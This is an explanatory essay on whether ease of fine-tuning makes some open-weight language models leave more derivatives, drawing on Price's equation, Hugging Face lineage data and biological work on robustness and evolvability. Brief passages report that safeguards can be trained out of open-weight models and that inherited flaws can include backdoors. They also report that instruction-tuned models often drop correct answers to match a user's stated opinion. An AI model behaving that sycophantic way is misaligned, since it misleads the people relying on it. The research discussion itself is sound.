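# Ease of fine-tuning and selection among open-weight AI models

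## What does it mean to call fine-tunability a fitness trait?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Many companies and hobbyists modify such a model before they use it. They train it further on their own examples, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or blend it with another model, and a good number publish the result. Each project starts with choosing a base model, which is the existing model it builds on.

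Suppose a hobbyist has one graphics card and four hundred annotated chess games, and wants a model that comments on games in the same style. Two base models fit on the card, and model A scores slightly higher than model B on the usual public tests. But after an evening of training, model B comments well and still handles history questions and arithmetic about as well as before, while model A has learned the style less fully and become noticeably worse at everything else. A hobbyist who tries both will keep the fine-tuned version of model B, and if they publish it online, model B gains a descendant.

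Real models can differ in this way. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of OLMo-2-1B, an open research model with about a billion parameters, changing only one training setting. The version with the customary setting had the lowest error in predicting unseen text, the measure that developers normally watch (2.6088, against 2.6208 and 2.7064 for two others). Yet those two did noticeably better after further training on reasoning tasks. Such reversals were exceptions in these experiments, where lower error mostly went with better results after further training. They are easy to miss because one team often picks the model that looks best before adaptation, and a different team adapts it.

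If enough people choose as the hobbyist did, models that are easy to fine-tune will leave more descendants than models that are hard to change. Fine-tunability would then be what evolutionary biologists call a fitness trait, a property that raises the expected number of descendants.

### How one model becomes the parent of another

A language model is essentially a very long calculation, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers used in that calculation. In pretraining, the maker runs an enormous amount of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that it predicts the next fragment of text a little better. The resulting model continues text fluently but follows instructions unreliably. Most makers therefore add a second round of training, called post-training, on material such as questions paired with good answers. Either version can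 serve as a base model. Under the definition in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a release needs to include only the weights to count as open-weight, and most makers keep the training data and training pipeline private.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data. In a full fine-tune, a downstream developer (anyone who adapts a model that someone else made) updates all of the base model's weights. This takes much more memory than running the model, because the computer must store a correction for every weight as well as the weight itself.

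Training an adapter takes far fewer resources than updating all of a model's weights. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves each large table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, A and B. The model then computes with W + γAB, where γ is a fixed scaling factor, and only A and B change during training. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 numbers. If A has 16 columns and B has 16 rows, together they hold 131,072, which is under 1% of that total. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) uses the same example to explain the reduction. The hobbyist with one graphics card would almost certainly train an adapter.

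Two other operations produce new models with little or no training. Quantization stores each weight less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts a seven-billion-parameter model from about 14 gigabytes to about 3.5. Merging combines two or more models into one, for instance by averaging their weights.

Most of what anyone knows about these family relations comes from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. Each model there can have a "model card", a text file with a block of structured data at the top. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, an uploader can name the parent in a field called base_model, or list several parents for a merge. The site then infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized version or a merge, unless the uploader has specified the relation.

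The record of which models descend from which is useful but rough. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, assembled family trees from a snapshot of 1.86 million models but found model cards for only about 67% of them. Missing cards were far more common among models with no recorded relatives, so some of those models probably have unrecorded parents. The kind of descendant also matters. Eighteen models descend directly from the base model in the tree of IBM's Granite 3.1, of which five are fine-tunes and the rest are quantizations. A quantized copy suggests that somebody wanted to run Granite on modest hardware, but it hardly shows that anybody found the model easy to fine-tune.

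### Learning and forgetting

Fine-tunability has two parts: how much of the wanted new behaviour a model gains for a given effort, and how much of its old ability it keeps. A gain in one can come with a loss in the other. Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta, on up to 20 billion tokens (text fragments) of Python code. The full fine-tune solved 26% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt, and the best adapter solved 22%. But the adapter kept more of the model's old ability, scoring 0.617 on tests of common sense and general science, compared with 0.545 for the full fine-tune.

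Both results come from one base model, so it is hard to say how fine-tunable that model is. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) address this in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* by fine-tuning each base model many times under different settings. They record each run's error on the new task and its error on text like the pretraining data, then keep the runs that no other run beats on both. Plotted together, these runs form a curve showing the best available trade-off between learning and forgetting. If model B's curve lies entirely below model A's, B is more fine-tunable. If the curves cross, the answer depends on how much forgetting a developer can accept.

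Han and colleagues define "plasticity" only by performance on the new task after fine-tuning, so a model could score well while losing much of what it knew. That loss might not matter to a hobbyist who only wants a model to play chess, but it would matter to a company that wants one assistant for many jobs.

### Three senses of "hard to modify"

People who complain that a model is hard to modify may mean that training breaks it, that training barely changes it, or that the obstacle lies outside the training process. These problems have different remedies, and treating them as one causes much confusion.

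A model is fragile if a change of a given size to its weights destroys a lot of existing ability. Watts and colleagues give an approximation that holds for small changes:

forgetting ≈ ½ × (size of the change)² × curvature

Curvature here means how sharply the model's error curves upward as the weights move in the direction of fine-tuning. The same size of weight change can therefore raise error much more in one model than in another. The maker has some control over curvature. Watts and colleagues trained an existing OLMo-2-1B further with a method that favours low curvature, and compared it with the same model after the standard recipe. The low-curvature version showed 31% less forgetting when they fine-tuned it on mathematics, and 40% less when they quantized it to 4 bits.

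A model can become more fragile even as it appears to improve. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, compared two stages of one pretraining run of OLMo-1B, at 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. The later model was better before fine-tuning, but after the same instruction training it did about 3% worse on an instruction-following test and 2% worse on a science test. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) traces a similar effect to the end of pretraining, when makers shrink each training step, and reports that models taken after that point have higher curvature and forget more. It is unclear how far this extends to large models. Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in a seven-billion-parameter OLMo trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

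Resistance is the persistence of a particular behaviour when someone trains the model to drop it. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that pretrained models tend to keep the patterns of their original training. It also reports that when post-trained models are trained in the reverse direction, they drift back toward those patterns, and do so faster the more post-training they have had. Here resistance works against the maker, because the changes made in post-training tend not to last under further training. Resistance can also work in the maker's favour. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text on hazardous biology from the pretraining data. The resulting models resisted attempts to train the knowledge back in for far longer than models with safeguards added afterwards, and showed no loss in unrelated abilities.

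Obstruction covers barriers to fine-tuning that are unrelated to how the weights respond. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to fine-tune, which puts them beyond most individuals. Software may not yet support a new design. Licences may also attach conditions. For example, the licence for Google's Gemma models requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include the agreement, and it prohibits certain uses. Legal barriers seem to be the least effective kind. Laufer and colleagues found that about 15% of fine-tunes carry a different licence from their parent, and that most of these changes are from restrictive terms to permissive ones, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's licence.

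Three invented cases show that a model can have one of these problems without the others. The first is a small model with a permissive licence that was pretrained for a very long time. It learns to write in a pirate's voice from fifty examples but loses the ability to do long division, so it is fragile but neither resistant nor obstructed. The second is a mid-sized model that learns Welsh contract law without losing other abilities, but still declines to recommend drug doses after several rounds of training meant to make it do so. It is resistant on that one point and otherwise easy to fine-tune. The third has a trillion parameters and a licence that forbids publishing derivatives. A company with a large computing cluster and a special agreement can fine-tune it easily for any purpose, but it is effectively closed to a hobbyist with one graphics card.

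After a failed fine-tuning project, a downstream developer can usually tell whether the base model was fragile or resistant by testing for both the new behaviour and the old abilities. If the model learned the new behaviour but got worse at things it could do before, it was fragile. If its old abilities are intact but it never learned the new behaviour, it was resistant, or the training was too short or badly set up, which is harder to rule out.

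### Robustness, evolvability and fitness

Biologists have studied similar questions for longer. Wagner (2007), in *Robustness and evolvability*, calls a living system robust to mutation if it keeps its function or structure when its parts mutate, and evolvable if its mutations can produce heritable variation. Tawfeeq, Voordeckers and colleagues (2024), in *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability*, also require the variation to be adaptive. Robustness and evolvability seem to exclude each other, because a system that absorbs mutations without visible effect produces little that is new. Wagner argues that for RNA molecules this conflict exists at one level of description but not at another. Fine-tuning gives another reason to doubt that the two exclude each other, because a model that keeps its old abilities while its weights change is robust in roughly the biologist's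 sense, and that robustness makes it easier to adapt.

If the fittest models are defined as those with the most derivatives, then "the fittest models leave the most derivatives" is true by definition and explains nothing. Critics of Darwin made the same complaint about the survival of the fittest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, philosophers of biology usually answer it by treating fitness as a disposition. Just as a fragile glass may never break, an organism disposed to have many offspring may have none through bad luck. A base model's fitness is then the number of derivatives it can be expected to leave, given its properties and surroundings. A good model may leave far fewer than that if, for example, its download link is broken during its launch week.

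On this reading, fine-tunability is a fitness trait if base models that are easier to fine-tune have more derivatives, on average, than otherwise similar models that are harder to fine-tune. This could easily be false. Developers might be unable to judge fine-tunability before choosing a model, or they might judge it correctly and still choose a model for its famous name, convenient size or better tutorials. The claim could also be true without amounting to natural selection in the full sense, which requires, among other things, that the makers of base models carry the trait over into their next models.

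### What is at stake for safeguards

The claim matters most for the properties that makers want a model to keep. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges safeguards to be much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, since anyone with the weights can train against them. Tse and colleagues point out that even fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets can weaken safeguards by accident. They add that when a few base models underlie a large share of applications, a flaw in one of them spreads to all its derivatives, and a corrected version helps only the developers who adopt it.

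*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes resistance to harmful fine-tuning a key goal for open-weight models and names careful selection of training data as one of the best current methods. But if downstream developers favour models that are easy to change, a maker who builds in durable values or safeguards may lose users to a competitor who leaves them out. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) urges makers to invest in such safeguards, but acknowledges that preventing misuse while keeping a model accessible is far from straightforward.

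Whether resistance to fine-tuning reduces a model's adoption depends largely on how narrow the resistance is. The models of O'Brien and colleagues remained poor at one hazardous subject but performed normally elsewhere, so a chess hobbyist would have no reason to avoid them, though someone building a tutor for microbiology students might. If resistance does reduce adoption, it will probably do so where a safeguard blocks behaviour close to what ordinary developers want.

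## How can developers' choices act as natural selection?

If a model loses some of its users because of a safeguard, natural selection can turn that loss into a change in later models only if three conditions hold. Individuals must vary, their differences must affect how many offspring they leave, and offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that made the difference. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out these conditions in 1970, and *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) builds on them. They do not require genes, so in principle they can apply to models in a public repository.

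*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) points out that humans decide which AI systems get computing resources, and therefore which lineages grow. This is closer to pigeon breeding than to selection in the wild, though few downstream developers plan how a lineage should change, as a breeder would. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for cases where owners simply keep their best animals and the breed changes as a result. The hobbyist with the chess games selects in much the same way, wanting a good commentator and having no view about the future of language models.

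### Variation, reproduction and inheritance in base models

Experiments by Han and colleagues showed that base models vary in how easily they can be fine-tuned. Base models also differ widely in how many derivatives developers make from them. Hugging Face passed three million models by 2026, and according to *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026), most public models are fine-tunes, distillations or merges of a few foundation models. In *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, Cebrian (2026) found the same concentration among models that handle images as well as text. Of the recorded fine-tunes in which both the parent and the derivative were of this type, 28% came from one parent and 49% came from three.

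A model can also leave many derivatives because it came out early or because people copy what others already use, so unequal reproduction alone does not amount to selection for fine-tunability.

Inheritance is the hardest condition to judge. A derivative starts as an exact copy of its parent's weights and keeps many of the parent's traits. *Inherited Weights* (2026) lists the parent's knowledge, way of splitting text into tokens, cultural defaults, licence terms, and hidden flaws such as backdoors. But fine-tunability concerns how weights respond to further training, and the training that produced the derivative may have changed that response.

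### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist who later turned to evolutionary theory, found a way to separate the effect of selection from the effect of imperfect inheritance. Suppose every base model had a fine-tunability score m between 0 and 1. (This is a simplification, since the trade-off between learning and forgetting may not reduce to one number.) Let w be the number of derivatives that a base model leaves. The average score then changes, from the base models to their derivatives, by

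Δm̄ = Cov(w, m)/w̄ + E(wΔm)/w̄

A bar marks an average, so w̄ is the average number of derivatives per base model. The selection term is Cov(w, m)/w̄. Cov(w, m) is the covariance of w and m, which is positive when models with higher scores tend to have more derivatives. Dividing by w̄ makes the numbers of derivatives relative, so the term would stay the same if every model had twice as many.

The other part, E(wΔm), is the transmission term. Δm is the difference between a base model's score and the average score of its derivatives. The term averages this difference over all the base models, with more weight on those that left more derivatives. It would be zero if derivatives always had the same scores as their base models.

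In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) derives the equation using only counting and averaging. The average score among the derivatives is E(w(m + Δm))/w̄, because each parent counts once for every derivative it leaves. Subtracting the parents' average, m̄, gives the two terms above.

If two base models are equally common at the start and have tunability scores of 0.8 and 0.4, their average score is 0.6. Suppose the more tunable model has 3 derivatives and the other has 2, for an average of 2.5. Multiplying each score by its model's number of derivatives gives 2.4 and 0.8, which average 1.6. The covariance is 1.6 − (2.5 × 0.6) = 0.1, and dividing by 2.5 gives a selection term of 0.04. Counting the derivatives directly gives the same increase, from 0.6 to 0.64, because three derivatives at 0.8 and two at 0.4 average 0.64.

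If each derivative is 0.05 less tunable than its parent, the transmission term is −0.05 and the average falls from 0.60 to 0.59, even though developers favoured the more tunable model. Any average loss above 0.04 would outweigh the effect of their choices. The 0.05 is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real change, which could even be an increase.

Gardner also shows that the selection term equals the variance in the trait multiplied by the slope of a straight line relating relative fitness to the trait. In the example, the variance is 0.04 and the slope is 1. If the two models had scored 0.62 and 0.58, the same slope would have produced a change of only 0.0004. So if makers all settle on similar training methods, even a strong preference among downstream developers will produce little change.

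The equation is true by definition, so some critics find it empty. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer's joke that a team will win the next match by scoring more goals than its opponents. He replies that a child learning football needs to know exactly that. For base models, the equation shows what someone would have to measure. Counting derivatives gives w, but testing for selection also requires a fine-tunability score for each parent, and testing for its lasting effect requires scores for the derivatives too.

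A positive covariance could be due to chance, especially when a few parents have most of the descendants. If the most popular of ten base models happens to be easy to fine-tune, the covariance will probably be positive even if nobody chose the model for that reason. Gardner's remedy is to use expected numbers of offspring instead of actual ones. This fits the idea of fitness as a disposition but is much harder to do with real data.

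### Inheritance in the Hugging Face records

Laufer and colleagues looked for inheritance in the metadata of the 1.86 million models in their dataset, treating each model's record as its DNA. A record lists details such as the model's licence, languages, task and software library. To compare two records, they counted the terms in each, weighted rare terms more heavily than common ones using the standard TF-IDF method, and calculated the cosine similarity of the two weighted lists. The score ranges from 0 for records with no terms in common to 1 for records with the same mix of terms. They compared only fine-tunes, partly because adapters and quantized copies are much less likely to have descendants of their own.

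Related models resembled each other more than random pairs did. But two fine-tunes of the same parent were, on average, more alike than either was to the parent, which is the opposite of what random copying errors would produce. If a parent has ten tags and each child changes two at random, each child still shares eight tags with the parent, while two children usually share only six or seven with each other. If every child instead changes the same two tags in the same way, the children share all ten tags with each other but still only eight with the parent. The Hugging Face records look more like the second case, presumably because developers choose their changes, whereas mutations in living things are largely undirected.

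Individual traits also changed mostly in one direction. About 15% of fine-tunes changed their parent's licence, and 84% of those changes fit a single ordering of the twenty most common licences, with Gemma and Llama licences near the start. The listed task changed in 23% of cases, and 95% of those changes followed a single order. Derivatives tended to list fewer languages than their parents and to shift towards English. A child's model card was about half as long as its parent's, and around 30% of derivatives had cards with wording such as "automatically generated".

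Laufer and colleagues attribute these trends to environmental pressures. In Price's equation, though, a difference between parent and child belongs to the transmission term. The licence changes show that developers alter this trait as they copy models, mostly in one direction, but not whether models with permissive licences have more derivatives.

These traits also describe a model's metadata, not its behaviour. A developer can change a licence field without changing the weights, and fine-tuning software often writes the model card itself, which may explain some of the similarity between siblings. The family trees have gaps too. For example, two sizes of the same Qwen release count as unrelated because each is its own base model. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) also notes that uploaders report parentage voluntarily and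 the site cannot check it.

### What derivatives keep from their parents

Fine-tuned models carry traces of their ancestry. Ogawa and colleagues built 25 small family trees by repeatedly fine-tuning models, then tried to reconstruct the trees from the probability each model gave to particular answers. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the answers in its training data, and a child model keeps much of the increase its parent acquired. Given the original training examples, the method identified the right parent 74% of the time, compared with 17% or less for guessing.

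*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports an even clearer signal. It used an internal pattern connected with refusing requests to match all 76 derivatives tested, including merged and quantized models, to the correct one of six base families. Such signals can fade. In small image-recognition networks, *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) found that similarity to the ancestor lasted for several rounds of fine-tuning but fell with each one. A derivative with a recognisable refusal pattern may also no longer refuse any requests.

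Related models also tend to perform similarly on tests. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, studied 2,934 models and found that knowing a model's relatives improved predictions of its scores. The correlation between predicted and actual performance was up to 7 to 10 percentage points higher than with methods that ignored ancestry.

For behaviour, the cleanest experiment is probably in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025). It fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on both their own usual instruction dataset and the other's, three times per combination. It then tested the results for 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, where mentioning a figure such as 74% pulls the model's next estimate towards it. The models' biases grouped better by pretrained parent than by instruction dataset, which suggests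 that the biases came more from pretraining. The grouping scores were 0.104 and 0.028 on a scale that runs up to 1, so even the better grouping was loose, but the pattern appeared again in other people's fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B.

How deeply a habit is rooted seems to matter. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked models for arbitrary choices, first directly and then within everyday situations. When asked for a random popular butterfly, Olmo-3-7B named the monarch every time, and it did so in 93% of the everyday versions, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. When asked for a random number, its most common answer was 42, which fell from 73% of answers to 13% in everyday versions, such as one about a raffle ticket. Vo and colleagues call the monarch habit deep and the 42 habit shallow.

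The pretrained Olmo model already had deep biases on 9.8% of the questions, and all of its post-training raised that only to 12.6%. Shallow biases grew from 8.0% to 38.9% over the same stages. Further fine-tuning meant to make answers more varied cut deep biases by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3, though part of that difference may be because there were fewer deep biases to remove.

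Leanings in values can persist too. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which score other models' answers during post-training and usually start out as language models. When scoring one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, reward models built on Llama gave relatively high marks to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom", and those built on Gemma to words about relationships, such as "love". The researchers then trained reward models from one small Llama and one small Gemma on identical data with identical settings. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Offsetting it took roughly 100,000 or more comparisons between answers, and models built on Qwen still showed a gap after 100,000. The hobbyist's fine-tuning on four hundred chess games is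 therefore unlikely to offset the leanings a model already has.

Models acquire other traits after pretraining. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examined cases where a hint in the prompt, such as the user's own opinion, leads a model to abandon a correct answer it would otherwise give. Pretrained models almost never did this. In one comparison, the rate rose from 5.3% before instruction training to 57.7% after it. *Value Drifts* (2025) likewise finds that instruction training generally sets a model's values, and that later training on people's preferences rarely changes them much. But many downstream developers start from an instruction-tuned model, so their models inherit these traits too.

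Fine-tuning's effects on safeguards are less predictable. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) compared adapters and similar methods on several base models and found that fine-tuning could weaken safety, improve it or leave it unchanged. Gemma became less safe in all eleven categories of harm, while Llama's safety held up best. Such rankings call for caution because Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that conclusions about the effects of fine-tuning can depend on the safety test and the evaluator. Some of their fine-tuned models gave incoherent answers, which automated judges assessed unreliably.

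None of these experiments measured whether derivatives inherit fine-tunability from their parent model. Testing this would require comparing the trade-off between learning and forgetting in a base model and several of its derivatives. Until then, the inheritance of habits and leanings is only indirect evidence that fine-tunability is inherited, because a derivative could keep all its parent's leanings and still be more fragile under further fine-tuning.

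### Passing on weights and passing on recipes

A derivative model inherits by copying weights, while a new base model usually inherits a training recipe, because developers normally begin pretraining from random weights. The recipe consists of the data mix, network design, training settings and post-training, and developers may reuse their own last recipe or borrow from a competitor's. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) counts both copying weights and retraining with a modified recipe as descent, and argues on that basis that lineages of models can meet Darwin's conditions. The two routes have very different consequences for fine-tunability.

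Some evidence suggests that training recipes carry traits forward. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found that refusal behavior stays fairly stable across successive models from the same developer. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, the share of harmless requests refused on one test rose from 6.6% to 8.6%, and harmful answers stayed below 0.12%. Successive Qwen models consistently refused few harmless requests. They attribute this stability to post-training goals, but they had only a few generations per family, and the differences between families were not statistically significant.

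Christian and colleagues found something similar across model sizes, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, the Llama leaned towards "freedom" and the Gemma towards "love". This is weaker evidence for recipes than it looks, because developers sometimes train their smaller models on the outputs of larger ones.

Training a model on another model's outputs does not reliably pass on every trait, either. DeepSeek's R1 model avoids certain political subjects. DeepSeek also trained and released smaller models using R1's answers, and *R1dacted* (2025) found only limited censorship in these distilled models.

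The spread of image understanding shows how the two routes can work together. Cebrian used the same snapshot of Hugging Face as Laufer and colleagues, and found that 50 of 22,928 fine-tunes of text-only models (0.2%) carried a label for handling images and text together. Among fine-tunes of models that already had such a label, 66% had one too. About 60% of the models with this ability had no recorded parent. Some of those probably did have a parent, and many reuse the weights of a text model inside a larger design. Even so, the ability seems to have mostly arrived when makers released new base models, and then spread as downstream developers copied the weights.

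If fine-tunability behaves in the same way, downstream developers can spread it but do little to create it. In the worked example with perfect copying, repeating the same choices would raise the average from 0.64 to about 0.68 in the next round and then closer to 0.8, but never higher, because no model in the population scores above 0.8. Merging, which *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* compares to sexual recombination, might combine the strengths of two parents. Someone might also produce a fine-tune that is easier to adapt than its parent, and others might build on it. Either would help people who use that family of models, but the next base model would still start from random weights, so only a change of recipe could make it easier to fine-tune.

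A base model with ten thousand derivatives is therefore very fit as measured by the spread of its weights, but it contributes nothing to the next generation of base models unless some maker reuses part of its recipe. To apply Price's equation to recipes, we would have to redefine w as the number of later base models that adopt a recipe. Developers' choices affect that number only if makers notice which models people adapt, conclude that ease of fine-tuning is part of the reason, and work out what made those models easy to fine-tune.

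The last step may be the hardest. In the experiments by Han and colleagues, the useful difference was one training setting, which a competitor could easily overlook while copying the data and the network design. A maker who copied the right setting could still lose the benefit by changing other things. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* argues that improvements accumulate only if the rate of variation is limited. Makers often change the data, the design and the length of training all at once, and Springer and colleagues' results suggest that longer pretraining alone can make a small model harder to fine-tune.

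## Does robustness help or hinder evolvability in living things?

Organisms, like training recipes, can accumulate improvements only if each change leaves most of what already works intact. Robustness helps with this, but it also reduces the differences between organisms that natural selection can act on. If all the finches in a population grow the same beak whatever mutations they carry, selection can't favor bigger beaks when the local seeds become larger. By this reasoning, robust organisms should adapt slowly.

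Robust traits do evolve, though. *The effect of mutational robustness on the evolvability of multicellular organisms* (Jiang, Kreitman and Reinitz, 2023) gives the example of certain bristles on a fruit fly's back. Their number is very stable within a species, but it differs between species reliably enough to help taxonomists classify them.

Whether robustness helps or hinders evolvability depends partly on where the robustness comes from. Lenski, Barrick and Ofria (2006), in *Balancing Robustness and Evolvability*, point out that proofreading during DNA copying must hold back adaptation, because it reduces the supply of useful mutations along with harmful ones. Duplicate genes could help or hinder, since a spare copy can mask the benefit of a mutation in the original but can also evolve a function of its own. The answer is least clear when mutations occur at the usual rate but have no visible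 effect.

Such mutations can build up unnoticed. Tawfeeq and colleagues describe experiments on Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold properly. When researchers impaired it in fruit flies, one strain developed eye defects and another developed wing defects, because the strains already carried different mutations whose effects Hsp90 had been suppressing. Those mutations were harmful, but other hidden mutations might help in a new environment.

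### Genotype networks

Wagner resolves the conflict by distinguishing the robustness of a genotype, a genetic sequence, from the robustness of a phenotype, the trait that the sequence produces. His test case was RNA, a chain of units that come in four kinds. The order of the units is the genotype, and the shape the chain folds into is the phenotype. A chain of 30 units has more than 10¹⁸ possible sequences but only tens of millions of possible shapes, so an average shape has billions of sequences that fold into it. It is often possible to get from one of these sequences to another by changing one unit at a time, keeping the same shape throughout. Biologists call a set of sequences connected in this way a genotype network, or neutral network.

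For a smaller example, suppose a genotype has four positions, each 0 or 1, so every genotype has four neighbours one mutation away. Four genotypes produce a round shape, and each of the other twelve produces a unique shape.

| Round genotype | Neighbours that are also round | Neighbours with a new shape |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0001 | 1000, 0100, 0010 |
| 0001 | 0000, 0011 | 1001, 0101 |
| 0011 | 0001, 0111 | 1011, 0010 |
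| 0111 | 0011 | 1111, 0101, 0110 |

Genotype 0001 is fairly robust because half of its mutations leave it round, but a single mutation can give it only two new shapes. Genotype 1110, outside the network, has no robustness, and all four of its mutations produce new shapes. So among individual genotypes, robustness reduces variation. But single mutations from the round network as a whole can produce eight new shapes, twice as many as from 1110. A population that starts at 0000 is four mutations away from the shape produced by 1111, but only one mutation away once harmless mutations have spread it along the network to 0111.

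Wagner found both patterns in RNA. Across 75,000 sequences, the more robust ones had fewer different shapes among their neighbours (correlation −0.64), but across 25,000 shapes, the more robust ones had networks that bordered more different shapes (correlation 0.55). Robust shapes tend to have larger networks, and two sequences on the same network usually have quite different neighbours, so a larger network borders many more shapes.

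The positive correlation depends partly on an estimate. The networks are too large to search completely, so Wagner sampled 100 sequences from each network, counted the new shapes around them, and multiplied by a measure of the network's size. Since robust shapes have larger networks, the multiplication itself produces part of the correlation. His simulated populations are better evidence because they did not need this estimate. He started populations of 500 identical sequences, mutated them, and replaced any that lost their shape. After ten generations, populations with a robust shape had an average of 2,118 new shapes within one mutation, compared with 874 for populations with a less robust shape.

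However, when Wagner let single sequences mutate at random until they reached a chosen target shape, the robustness of the starting sequence made almost no difference to how long the search took. A typical search passed through 63 shapes on the way, so the properties of the starting sequence soon stopped mattering.

### Why intermediate robustness can be fastest

*A tractable genotype–phenotype map modelling the self-assembly of protein quaternary structure* notes that Wagner's argument is mainly about the fixed layout of possible genotypes. How quickly a population adapts also depends on how it moves through them. Draghi, Parsons and colleagues modelled that process mathematically in *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation* (2010).

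In their model, a population has N individuals, and each new offspring mutates with probability μ. A mutation is neutral with probability q, which measures robustness. Otherwise, the offspring takes on one of the K phenotypes, out of P alternatives, that a single mutation of its parent's genotype can produce. A neutral mutation leaves the phenotype unchanged but replaces the K phenotypes that the next mutation could produce with a new random set. All the alternatives are lethal until the environment changes and one of them becomes the best. The model gives the average time before that phenotype appears.

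An individual is "adaptable" if the new best phenotype is among the K within its reach. Robustness increases the supply of adaptable individuals, because more mutants survive and each survivor has a K/P chance of being adaptable. But robustness also makes it less likely that an adaptable individual's next mutation will change its phenotype at all. With K = 5 and P = 100, a simplified calculation gives these figures:

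| Robustness (q) | Adaptable mutants per 100 mutations (100 × q × K/P) | Chance that the next mutation gives the best phenotype ((1 − q)/K) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The product is largest when q is one half. The full model also includes the random loss of adaptable individuals, and its best value of q can differ. The best value rises as K/P falls, because adaptable individuals become rarer and the population has to try more genotypes to find one. If K equals P, every individual is already adaptable, so neutral mutations add nothing and robustness only slows adaptation.

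Draghi and colleagues checked whether K is smaller than P in simulated RNA molecules of 40 units, and estimated that K was about 19 and P was over 60,000. The simulated RNA populations adapted fastest at intermediate robustness. In larger populations or at higher mutation rates, robustness is more likely to simply slow adaptation, presumably because a population that produces many mutants will contain adaptable individuals anyway.

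The best level of robustness for adaptation may be much higher when each gene affects several traits. Jiang and colleagues simulated organisms in which one gene could affect many types of cell, so a mutation that improved one trait often damaged others. These organisms adapted best when robustness was about 0.99, compared with about 0.5 in a standard network model.

### Experiments on programs, viruses and proteins

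Elena and Sanjuán (2008), in *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms*, studied this question with Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. They evolved 180 lineages under various mutation rates and population sizes, and kept the 62 whose most common program could perform all four logic tasks that earned rewards. They compared the most robust of these programs with the most fragile. The two were about equally fit, but about 40% of mutations were neutral in the robust program, compared with 10% in the fragile one.

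The researchers added four new tasks and started 50 populations from each program. At a mutation rate of 0.3 per genome, the fragile program's descendants were ahead for about the first 500 units of time, after which the robust program's descendants led. At a tenth of that rate, the robust program's descendants didn't take the lead until about time 6,500. Across all 62 programs, robustness had a weak positive correlation with long-run adaptation, between about 0.10 and 0.17 depending on the mutation rate. With 73 new tasks instead of four, the long-run correlation was close to zero or slightly negative. The long-run benefit of robustness was therefore small and may not extend to complicated environments.

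The slow start is surprising, because useful mutations were more common in the robust program (6.6% of mutations, compared with 0.3%). Elena and Sanjuán attribute the slow start to slightly harmful mutations, which do so little damage in a robust program that selection is slow to remove them. The programs reproduce asexually, so a useful mutation that arises alongside harmful ones cannot separate from them.

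High mutation rates can favour robustness even when there is nothing new to adapt to. In this effect, called survival of the flattest, robust genotypes outcompete fitter ones that mutations damage more easily. Mehra and Hintze (2024), in *The Role of Pleiotropy and Epistasis on Evolvability and Robustness*, simulated populations that had to pass through low fitness to reach higher fitness. The organisms that reached it first were highly evolvable, but as mutation rates rose, more robust competitors increasingly displaced them.

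*Robustness promotes evolvability of thermotolerance in an RNA virus* (McBride, Ogbunugafor and Turner, 2008) studies φ6, a virus that infects bacteria. In an earlier experiment, some φ6 populations had evolved with one virus in each infected cell, and others with two or three viruses usually sharing a cell. Viruses that share a cell can use one another's proteins, which hides the effects of harmful mutations. The populations in which viruses shared cells had become less robust, probably because each virus no longer needed its own protection against such mutations.

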